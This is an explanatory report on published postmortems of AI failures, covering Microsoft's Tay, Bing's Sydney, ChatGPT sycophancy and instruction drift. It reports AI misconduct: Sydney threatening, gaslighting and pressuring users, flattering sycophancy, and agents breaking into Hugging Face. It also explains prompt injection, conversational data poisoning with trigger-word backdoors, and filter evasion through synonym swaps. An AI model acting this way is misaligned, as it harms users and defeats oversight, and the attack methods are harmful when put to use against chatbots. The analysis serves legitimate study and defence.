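# What postmortems of deployed AI failures since 2016 have explained

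## What counts as a mechanism and what counts as a patch

A postmortem is a written account of what went wrong in an incident, why, and what the people responsible changed afterwards. Software companies have written them about outages for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now write them about systems that misbehave in use. Microsoft published one in 2016 about Tay, a chatbot that posted abuse on Twitter. OpenAI published one in 2026 about its own AI agents (systems that act through software tools), which had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Outsiders sometimes write them instead. Most postmortems pair an explanation with a fix. A fix can stop a behaviour even when nobody knows why it started, so a successful fix is not always evidence for the explanation.

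### Where a fault can enter

Most of these systems are large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A fault can enter such a product at three stages of training and in three parts of the running service.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Faults at this stage come from the collection, which may hold false statements, private information or text that someone planted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the New York Times's discovery that one of OpenAI's models could reproduce many of the newspaper's articles.

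A pretrained model continues text, and developers use post-training to make it behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, describes two steps in post-training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. The model learns bad habits from bad examples, and it can also pick up the bad habits of an older model that supplies them.

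Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings are a weighted combination of several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on users' approval gives them 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. With equal weights, the frank answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. Changing the weights therefore makes training favor flattery, even though neither signal is broken and both rate the answers as before.

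The remaining places lie outside the trained model. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts before the user's messages, which can do harm through what it contains or omits. In September 2024 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet telling it never to dismiss news from after its training cutoff as unverified or rumour. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the model had been confusing users who asked about recent events.

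Many products also feed the model retrieved text, such as web pages, emails or documents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV that tells the tool to approve it, and the model may comply. Security researchers call this prompt injection. David C explains that the model has no internal boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text.

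Finally, there is the ordinary software around the model, which assembles the prompt, runs the model and passes its output to tools or to the user. Ezell and colleagues call much of this code scaffolding. In their example of a scaffolding fault, a programming agent fails to correct a bug because it never receives all the error messages, though the model itself may be working correctly.

Developers can usually change a system prompt far faster than they can retrain a model, so where they apply a fix is weak evidence of where the fault arose. OpenAI blamed the faults in its April 2025 update on changes to training, but it first responded by editing the system prompt. It then went back to the previous model, which took about another 24 hours.

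### Four grades of explanation

A *patch* is a change that stops the visible behaviour without showing what caused it. If a shop's web application crashes when a customer named O'Brien tries to register, and the staff get it running again by restarting it, the restart is a patch. The usual patches for AI systems are rollbacks, limits on use and added instructions. A patch is often the right first step, and some patches help narrow down the cause. If going back to last week's version ends a failure, something in this week's changes probably contributed to it, but the rollback doesn't show which one.

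An engineer then looks at the error log and blames the database query. The query is a *named cause*, a component or change that someone holds responsible without published evidence that it was sufficient. Named causes are often correct, but people tend to state them with more certainty as they repeat them. OpenAI wrote that several changes, taken together, "may have played a part" in making its model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, teaching material on reinforcement learning, the lecturer says that the signal from user feedback "overpowered the primary rewards". The lecturer offers a reason and marks it as intuition, but states the event itself without the "may".

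Next the engineer tries names with and without an apostrophe. OBrien and Smith go through, but O'Brien and Sm'ith crash the application. Nothing else differs within each pair, so the apostrophe alone is enough to cause the crash. She has a *reproduced cause*, meaning that the failure appears when she adds the ingredient and disappears when she removes it. This is harder to show with language models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the experimenter has to run many trials and show that the failure rate rises and falls with the ingredient. The ingredient may be a reward signal or a portion of the training data. Researchers call the removal experiment an ablation.

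Even so, the engineer has learned only that apostrophes crash one form. The crash happens because the program pastes the surname into a command written in SQL, a database language that uses quotation marks to show where a piece of data begins and ends. For O'Brien, the program sends `surname = 'O'Brien'`. The database treats the apostrophe as the closing mark, reads the surname as O, and tries to process the remaining letters as part of the command. More generally, unescaped input (input whose special characters haven't been marked as plain text) can change the meaning of a query. This is a *general mechanism*, a causal account with stated conditions that predicts the same failure in other systems and has been confirmed there.

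The general account predicts much that the apostrophe experiment does not. Any program that pastes input into queries should be vulnerable, whoever wrote it. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes a 2008 case in which attackers compromised a large number of web servers with one string of text that worked against many different programs. The account predicts theft as well as crashes. In one of MITRE's examples, a user types `name' OR 'a'='a` into a search box. The added condition is always true, so the database returns every item in the table, including other people's. Banning apostrophes will not solve the problem, because programs do not put quotation marks around every field, and attackers can target the unquoted ones.

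The mechanism also leads to a design rule, which is to send the command and the data separately, using a parameterized query. The database then never interprets the data as a command, and the name O'Brien is stored with its apostrophe. MITRE notes that stripping the apostrophe from a name like O'Reilly might lower the risk but would record the wrong name.

Programmers have long understood how SQL injection works, but it still happens. Jeff Forristal wrote about the problem in 1998, and GCVE's *CWE-89*, a listing of reported vulnerabilities, now has 27,425 records of it. It was still in the top ten of MITRE's 2024 ranking of software weaknesses, according to OpenSSF's *CWE-89*, a guide for programmers. David C considers it rare in websites now, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. These claims can both be true, since the ranking covers far more software than websites.

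Some general mechanisms have no complete fix. Prompt injection is general because it threatens any product that mixes untrusted text with instructions. But David C argues that it has no counterpart to the parameterized query, because a language model processes instructions and data alike as text to continue, and that developers may never remove the weakness completely. He recommends limiting the damage instead, for example by giving a model that is processing a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger has.

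Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from start to finish. They call a description with black boxes between its stages a sketch. They also stress that an explanation can make an event intelligible and still be wrong. For example, George Gamow proposed that proteins form when their components fit into holes in the DNA helix, and James Watson adapted the idea to RNA. This would have explained how proteins form, but it was false. A named cause may likewise make a failure intelligible and be wrong, so it needs to be tested. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the four conditions that James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set for a good test. The intervention alone must set the suspected cause, it must not reach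 the effect by another route, it must not result from something that affects the outcome by another route, and it must leave the other causes as they were. Typing one name with and without its apostrophe comes close to meeting all four. A rollback that reverses five changes at once does not, because it alters the other four changes along with the suspected one.

Negative results can mislead too. The same encyclopedia entry gives an example from genetics, in which one group of genes produces a trait and a second group takes over if the first stops working. Disabling the first group changes nothing visible, even though those genes were producing the trait. Reward signals that push in the same direction could also substitute for one another, so an ablation that removes one and leaves the failure in place does not rule out that signal as a cause.

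### Whether the mechanism is real, and whether it caused this incident

Suppose the shop's application also went down last Tuesday. The engineer has proved that apostrophes crash it, but a full disk may have caused Tuesday's crash, and she can't rule that out from her experiments. She needs Tuesday's log to see whether anyone entered an apostrophe just before the crash. Showing that a given mechanism produced a particular incident is called *attribution*, and it takes different evidence from showing that the mechanism exists.

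American courts meet this problem in cases about toxic substances. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains that epidemiology concentrates on general causation, meaning whether an agent can cause a disease. *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues) says the plaintiff must also prove specific causation, meaning that the agent caused the plaintiff's own disease, because the court has to decide an individual case. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, but whether it caused Jones's cancer depends on facts about Jones.

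Two air accidents show that a mechanism established in one case may only appear to apply in another. In 1954 two Comet airliners, made by the British company de Havilland, crashed into the Mediterranean, one near Elba in January and one near Naples in April. A court of inquiry examined both. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954* reports the court's finding that metal fatigue broke the pressure cabin of the Elba aircraft. A test had shown that the cabin resisted fatigue poorly and that an aircraft of that age was at definite risk. Wreckage also showed that the cabin had failed first and in the same basic way as in the test. Nobody had recovered wreckage near Naples. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYY, Thursday 8 April 1954*, the court concluded that the explanation for Elba "appears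 to be applicable" but could form no definite opinion.

Laboratory research can show that a mechanism is real without showing that it caused a particular incident. Suppose researchers train a model with a reward for user approval and it begins to flatter, and the flattery falls when they remove the reward. This makes it more likely that the same mechanism caused a commercial chatbot's flattery two years earlier, but how much more likely depends on how closely the experiment resembles the product. The chatbot's approval signal had some unpublished weight, and the developer had changed several other things in the same update. To settle the matter, an investigator would need evidence such as the reward weights, the training data, or the results of repeating the training with one change left out.

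Outsiders seldom find such material in the public record. Ezell and colleagues note that incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive information such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). They want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has its own list of what an investigation needs.

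A developer who reverses exactly one change and sees the behaviour disappear can also be nearly certain that the change was responsible without knowing how it caused the behaviour.

### Which incidents qualify

An incident's severity is a poor guide to whether its causes are worth studying. Under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. A chatbot's strange verbal habit does little harm of this kind, though its developer may have traced the cause with unusual care. Many more serious events have no published explanation.

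This report includes an incident from Tay onwards only if the system was in use, either by the public or inside the company that built it, and somebody published an explanation specific enough for evidence to contradict. The claim that an update gave user feedback too much weight qualifies, because someone with access could retrain the model with a smaller weight and check whether the failure persists. Saying only that a model behaved unexpectedly is not specific enough. This standard favours developers that write detailed postmortems and excludes companies that publish nothing, so the included incidents probably make the industry's explanations look better than they are.

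## Learning from hostile users: Microsoft's Tay, 2016

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in how people talk online. It ran on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, and imitated a 19-year-old American girl for an audience aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Within hours it was praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing on 30 March, according to Wikipedia's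 *Tay (chatbot)*, and withdrew it again after it posted about drugs.

### What Microsoft published

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. The company came closest to blaming learning on Thursday, when it called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", as Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune. The same day, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

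On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published Microsoft's postmortem, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that a "coordinated attack" had exploited "a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot, but it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and was working on the flaw. Lee did not say what the flaw was, though he wrote that AI systems in general "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people".

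Readers have drawn incompatible explanations from Lee's apology. Lifehacker Australia quoted it as an admission about a "repeat after me" function. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) cites the same post as its source for the claim that users had corrupted Tay's training. Lee's text does not support one reading over the other.

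### The echo explanation

Davi Ottenheimer's blog post *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) gives the simpler account, which doesn't require Tay to have learned anything. A user would tell Tay to repeat after them, Tay would agree, the user would type something vile, and Tay would post it. The user could then share a screenshot of Tay's post alone, so that Tay seemed to have come up with the words.

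Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, worked out a timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of 4chan's /pol/ board began trolling Tay at about 11:00 on launch day. For nearly six hours they tried things more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/.

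There is good evidence that echoing produced many of the worst tweets, because anyone who could open the threads could see the command above the reply. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) drew on a search of Tay's tweets and also found that many of the nastiest were copies. Ottenheimer goes further, saying he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". His count is hard to repeat because he published only a small, non-random sample and Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets.

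The origin of the "repeat after me" command is much less certain. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), Thomas argued that Microsoft had used rules from ALICE, a free chatbot that answers set phrases with set replies, and had failed to remove one of them during testing. ALICE did have a rule for "repeat after me", but when Thomas typed the phrase into a public version of ALICE, he got back only three dots, and the rule in the file he found online gave a reply declining to play word games. The phrase that made ALICE echo was "repeat this". For Thomas to be right, Microsoft would have had to change the rule or use another library. He had no access to Tay's code and admitted that he might be wrong.

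### Tweets that were not echoes

The other explanation is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case study that explains Tay's failure this way. According to the version reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, malicious users tweeted abuse at Tay, which eventually led it to generate similar content.

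Some of Tay's offensive tweets were certainly not dictated by users. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas recovered the thread from Google's cache and found no command in it. Wikipedia gives another example, a reply denying the Holocaust. TechRadar quotes Tay's answer to some pro-Trump bait, in which Tay began by saying it had "heard ppl saying" that they wouldn't mind Trump.

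These replies show that Tay did more than echo users, but they don't establish poisoning. Tay may have learned the associations from the public data Microsoft trained it on before the launch. Thomas read the Gervais reply as an ordinary mistake by a program that strings together related words without understanding them. Chatbots also produce abuse that nobody deliberately taught them. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that writes harmless-looking questions that draw toxic replies from public chatbots, with no tampering with their training.

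Thomas first wrote that the trolls' phrases had entered Tay's language system and come back in later conversations. He then looked for an example, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day. Evidence of poisoning would be, for example, neutral questions that got harmless answers in the morning and abusive ones at night, with enough of them to rule out chance. Microsoft's logs could probably have settled the question, but the company never published them.

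### How poisoning through conversation works

Poisoning is still a real weakness. Suppose a developer retrains its chatbot every month on that month's conversations, a practice researchers call dialog-based learning. The developer splits the conversations into pairs, each with a few turns of context and the reply that followed. It keeps only the pairs where a person wrote the reply, because training the chatbot on its own replies would entrench its mistakes.

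Training then makes each recorded reply more probable after its context. If *c* is the context and the reply consists of the words *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, training increases

log P(*r*₁ | *c*) + log P(*r*₂ | *c*, *r*₁) + …

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. The model is in effect practising the human's side of the conversation.

An attacker therefore needs only an ordinary account. The attacker asks the chatbot about the weather, it answers that it's 45°F outside, and the attacker replies with an insult. The developer's data now contains a polite exchange about the weather with an insult as the correct next line. If the attacker carries on, the insult becomes part of the context for later training examples, and the model also learns to answer abuse with abuse. After the next round of training, it may insult people who have never encountered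 the attacker.

This lets us tell the two explanations apart. An echo appears only after the command and stops once the developer removes it. Poisoned behaviour can't begin until the model has updated on the bad data, but it then reaches other users and continues even if the developer removes the command. Both could have happened to Tay, since every slur a user dictated was also a message that Microsoft might have trained on.

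### The controlled test

Weeks and colleagues tested the mechanism on two chatbots. They built one from BART, a language model with 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using 13,118 everyday conversations from websites for English learners. The other was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on curated conversations meant to show empathy, knowledge and personality.

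The researchers used other chatbots to simulate ordinary users and generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each victim. They then replaced the user's lines with abuse in a chosen share of these conversations, and retrained each victim five times, each time on a random half of the resulting pairs. Each retrained chatbot then received 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 abusive ones, and a separate classifier identified toxic replies. The classifier missed about a third of toxic text in testing, so the true toxicity rates are probably higher than reported.

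The table gives the percentage of replies that the classifier labeled toxic when the abuse came from a chatbot the researchers had trained on toxic Reddit comments.

| Share of conversations attacked | BART, ordinary prompts | BlenderBot, ordinary prompts | BART, abusive prompts | BlenderBot, abusive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 9.58 | 4.64 |
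| 10% | 3.42 | 2.66 | 37.80 | 24.38 |
| 30% | 21.98 | 7.60 | 60.52 | 40.06 |

In the control, shown in the first row, chatbots retrained on clean conversations stayed almost entirely clean. Toxicity appeared when the researchers added abuse and rose with the amount, so the experiment reproduced the cause. A small amount of abuse mostly changed how the chatbots answered people who were already abusive, and it took far more to make the chatbots hostile to ordinary users.

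When the researchers used random toxic tweets instead, attacking 30% of conversations made the BART chatbot toxic on only 1.52% of ordinary prompts. They suggest that insults that fit the conversation are easier to learn. They also taught the chatbots to turn abusive when a particular harmless word came up. With 30% of conversations attacked, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 89.62% of prompts containing the word and 3.28% of the rest. BlenderBot resisted this unless the planted insults were repetitive, which would make them easier for a developer to spot.

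*Optimus* (2025) extends the evidence to three chatbots, one of them again BlenderBot. One test used a training set of 40,000 samples, 12,000 of them offensive. One type of sample teaches the chatbot to agree with a toxic statement, which is closer to how Tay responded to its baiters than plain insults are. But the researchers put the samples straight into the training data, so the results are better evidence of what poisoned data does than of how easily a user could introduce it by chatting.

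It is unclear how far the 2023 test applies to Tay. If Tay worked like the chatbots in that test, hostile users would have needed to supply a large share of its training conversations to get abuse in answer to neutral questions, and Microsoft would have had to retrain it on them within 16 hours. Microsoft published neither the share nor the retraining schedule. Tay may also have worked quite differently. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine, but Thomas couldn't check the claim. A system that stored users' phrases and looked them up could have reused one almost at once, with no retraining, and the test would then be a poor guide to Tay.

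He did quote a case with better records from a developer on the forum Hacker News, whose own chatbot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. The developer used his logs to trace the change to a single vitriolic user. This is only an anecdote, but nobody outside Microsoft has had Tay's logs to do the same.

### The comparison with XiaoIce

In his post, Lee explained the launch by pointing to XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft had released in China in 2014. He wrote that some 40 million people used it. Two days earlier, Fortune had put the figure at 15 million on the social network Weibo, so the two figures may measure different things. Motherboard noted that XiaoIce had never faced the kind of abuse Tay did.

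Differences between their users may explain why XiaoIce fared better than Tay, but the comparison can't show this, because the two chatbots also differed in language, platform and the rules around them, and possibly in design. Microsoft didn't disclose whether XiaoIce had an echo command or learned from its users' messages. Both explanations of Tay's failure fit XiaoIce's good record equally well, because neither predicts trouble until somebody attacks the chatbot.

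The more useful lesson is about Microsoft's reasoning before the launch. Friendly use by forty million people reveals very little about the flaws that a few hundred determined people on 4chan will find in an afternoon.

### A textbook case with thin evidence

Tay has become the standard example of data poisoning. The eCampusOntario textbook chapter *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* uses it as one, and *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) takes it as given that Tay learned from Twitter users. Conference slides by Cheruvu and colleagues cite the Guardian and the New York Times for this claim. The Guardian article, as Thomas quotes it, described Tay as mostly repeating other people's statements, and added that it learns from such interactions because of "the nature of AI". The reporters inferred that Tay learned this way from their understanding of AI, and later writers have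 repeated the inference as a finding.

MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines poisoning as modifying the data a model uses or the labels on that data. Nobody has published evidence that this happened to Tay and changed its replies. Echoing is the best-supported cause of many of the worst tweets, and the other offensive replies remain unexplained. Years later, without help from Microsoft's postmortem, researchers demonstrated poisoning through conversation in several chatbots under controlled conditions, so it is a general mechanism, or close to one.

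The echo flaw is fairly obvious, but it can also recur wherever strangers can put words into a company's account. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, repeated users' extremist posts because of its instructions rather than an echo flaw.

### What changed in practice

Microsoft responded at first with stopgaps, deleting tweets and blocking some of the users responsible, according to Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. Lee promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent, but the bot's accidental return the following week did not inspire confidence.

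Developers kept training on user conversations after Tay. Weeks and colleagues list the companion app Replika and OpenAI's ChatGPT among products that do so, and OpenAI later added users' thumbs-up ratings to its training rewards. Weeks and colleagues describe periodic retraining, which gives developers time to inspect the data before training on it. It is hard to establish whether Tay prompted this caution, since retraining in batches is also the convenient approach.

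Filtering helps a good deal against attackers who don't try to evade it. When Weeks and colleagues removed toxic samples before training and also screened the chatbot's replies, the BART chatbot's rate of toxic answers to abusive prompts fell from 60.52% to 5.42%. When the attacker swapped words for synonyms until a different toxicity classifier no longer flagged the text, the rate under the same defence rose to 18.24%. Perspective, a widely used commercial filter, caught only 17.3% of the abuse at its recommended setting.

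## Long conversations and a drifting persona: Bing Chat's Sydney, 2023

In February 2023, seven years after Tay, Microsoft opened a limited preview of the new Bing, which added a chatbot to the search engine. The chatbot used an OpenAI language model and web searches to answer questions. Within days, users were posting screenshots of its insults and threats. It sometimes called itself Sydney, a name Microsoft staff also used for it.

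Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected examples of the chatbot's hostile replies in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). After one user tweeted its confidential rules, Bing told him that those rules mattered more than not harming him. When another asked where the film Avatar 2 was showing nearby, Bing insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and said, "You have not been a good user". In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky mentions that Bing told a man it loved him and argued when he said he loved his wife. According to GeekWire, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that his conversation with Bing unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep.

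Microsoft had tested earlier versions abroad. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive responsible for Bing, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". But testers in India had reportedly seen the same behaviour in late 2022. Microsoft didn't mention the earlier tests in its two posts explaining the problem.

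### Microsoft's explanation and the cap

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a progress report from about a week into the preview, is mostly positive and says that 71% of users had given the AI answers a thumbs-up. It also says that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft believed this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes tried to reply in the tone of the question. It expected that most people would never see the tone problem, because triggering it took a lot of prompting.

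Two days later Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns a session and 50 a day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft justified the cap by reporting that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures show that the cap would inconvenience few people, but they are not evidence about whether length caused the hostility.

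Users complained anyway, and four days later Microsoft began loosening the cap, raising it to 6 turns a session and 60 a day. In the accompanying post, quoted in TipRanks' *Microsoft increasing limits on Bing chat sessions*, Microsoft now attributed the trouble to "a handful of cases". Microsoft also let users choose between precise, balanced and creative tones. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) reported that the limits rose to 10 and 120 on 8 March. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* covered the next increase.

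The cap eventually reached 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had first said the trouble began. Raising the cap might have tested the explanation that long conversations caused the hostility, but Microsoft was also changing the model. If the hostility did not return at 15 turns, the improvements to the model may be the reason.

### Competing explanations

A chatbot has no separate memory of a conversation, so at each turn the model receives the whole transcript again, with the operator's instructions at the top, and continues it. The *long context* explanation is that in a long session the instructions become a small part of the text, and the model may follow them less closely. Microsoft's remark about confusion is a version of this explanation.

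Microsoft's remark about tone suggests that the cause was imitation. Arguments in written text usually continue with more arguing, so a model trained to continue text will tend to argue back when a user provokes it. Unlike the poisoning that people suspected in Tay's case, this requires no retraining and ends with the conversation.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but they apply to any chatbot. ChatGPT also reread its transcripts, and many people argued with it. Hubinger's main observation was that Bing's failures seemed new, or worse than ChatGPT's, so a good explanation should account for why the two products behaved differently. The Avatar conversation also doesn't fit Microsoft's explanation well, because it began with an ordinary request and doesn't seem to have involved elaborate prompting.

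The best-known proposed explanation for the difference is that Microsoft skipped a stage of training. ChatGPT had gone through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people's judgments of the model's answers supply the reward. A commenter under Hubinger's post conjectured that Sydney had not. On this account, Microsoft hurriedly fine-tuned a new and more powerful OpenAI model on sample dialogues, perhaps adding data from its older chatbots, such as XiaoIce. The commenter suspected that the model had learned to bicker from people bickering with those chatbots.

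The commenter later added that the conjecture "has now been confirmed", but the evidence quoted in the thread is indirect. In a launch presentation, Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft, described the training in terms that the commenter took to mean it was purely supervised. The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the perils of rushing to integrate its technology without training it more. The warning does make undertraining more likely, but "more training" could mean more supervised fine-tuning, more safety testing and correction, or more RLHF on top of earlier RLHF. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI says in the quoted remarks that Sydney had no RLHF.

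Another commenter suggested sycophancy as a possible check. In his tests, some of OpenAI's RLHF-trained models were sycophantic, but none of the base models were. Sydney was notably disagreeable, so it looked more like a base model. The original commenter was less sure, because users reported that Sydney was polite until somebody started an argument.

Hubinger read the same screenshots more pessimistically. He was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be and said he didn't know the reason, but he offered "the scary hypothesis" that Bing might run on a larger pretrained model than ChatGPT, and that failures of this sort might be harder to train out of larger models. He cited an earlier paper he had co-authored, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, as some evidence. If Microsoft skipped a step, the remedy is to do it, but if Hubinger was right, the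 step would have worked less well on Bing than it had on ChatGPT, and would work even less well on larger models.

The last explanation is Karnofsky's best guess, that Bing was acting out a kind of story it had seen before. Pretraining data contains many stories about AIs that resent their makers, fall in love with humans or refuse to be switched off. A conversation in which a person confronts an AI about its secret name and hidden rules resembles a scene from one of these stories, so the model may write what the AI character would say. The blogger nostalgebraist later developed a broader version of this idea, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises. In this view, the assistant is itself a fictional character that developers have only sketched, and the model fills in the rest from its training data.

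Testing the fiction account properly would require removing stories about AI from the pretraining data, training the model again, and checking whether the hostility went away. This ablation is expensive, and nobody outside the two companies could have run it on Sydney's model. Later systems might provide weaker evidence, because press coverage of Sydney has become training data. In the thread, the commenter who proposed the RLHF conjecture predicted that future models would absorb the character, and reported a year and a half later that similar personas had appeared in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot. But if large chatbots tend towards this character for some other reason, they would produce it whether or not their training data mentioned Sydney.

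### What the cap could show

A cap of five turns should help under every one of these explanations.

| Explanation | Why a five-turn cap would help | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The instructions remain a large part of the text | Long chats go wrong even when they are dull |
| Imitation | A quarrel has less time to build | A hostile opening message is enough in a fresh chat |
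| Too little RLHF | Users reach fewer situations that training left uncovered | The same model stays calm in the same chats after more training |
| Fiction about AI | A story has less room to develop | Questions about the chatbot's nature set it off, and equally heated talk about football does not |

The cap would have seemed to work even if a conversation's length had no effect on how likely each reply was to be hostile. Suppose that chance is always 0.1%. The chance of at least one hostile reply is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, in a conversation of 50 turns, and about 0.5% in a conversation of 5. The share of sessions with a hostile reply falls by a factor of about ten, but a user who spends the daily allowance on ten five-turn sessions still has a 4.9% chance of getting one that day.

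Microsoft's cap on conversation length was a sensible patch that was quick to apply and caused most users little inconvenience, but it provides almost no evidence about the cause of the failure. Microsoft blamed the length and tone of conversations, but it published no experiment that varied either one and measured the results.

### Measuring drift

Researchers have since run such experiments on other models. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction always to reply in French or always to sound joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the message with a test question, and used a short program to score the new reply. For the French instruction, the program estimated the probability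 that the reply was in French.

They averaged the scores over 200 conversations with Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B. The chatbot's obedience to its system prompt fell significantly within the eight rounds, fewer than the fifteen questions Microsoft cited. It also gradually began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the way its partner talked. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to Microsoft's remark about tone.

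Li and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the process by which a model decides how much weight to give each earlier word when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1. If *α*ₜ,ᵢ is the weight that word *i* receives when the model has *t* words in front of it, and the system prompt is the first *s* words, then the prompt's share is

π(*t*) = *α*ₜ,₁ + *α*ₜ,₂ + … + *α*ₜ,ₛ

If the model spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would be *s*/*t*, its length divided by the length of the conversation so far. A prompt of 100 words would get 10% of the attention after 1,000 words and 2.5% after 4,000. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the researchers found instead that the share stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They said this showed only that attention to the prompt and obedience to it fall together, and they called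 the causal link a hypothesis.

Later work supports the decline itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies, including one by Robinette and others (2026) that found several kinds of model comply less as conversations get longer. Another, by Yan and others (2024), found that models eventually return to their default behaviour.

That last finding makes it hard to explain Sydney by length alone. A chatbot that forgets an instruction to speak French becomes an ordinary assistant speaking English, so one that starts threatening people when it forgets its instructions must already have bad default behaviour. Long context may therefore need to be combined with one of the other explanations, most obviously poor training. The long chat would have weakened the instructions, and the skipped training would have left the chatbot with no better behaviour to fall back on.

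### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a chatbot's default character. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They needed open models because their method depends on reading a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it handles each word. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that moving in some directions through that space corresponds to recognisable changes in behaviour.

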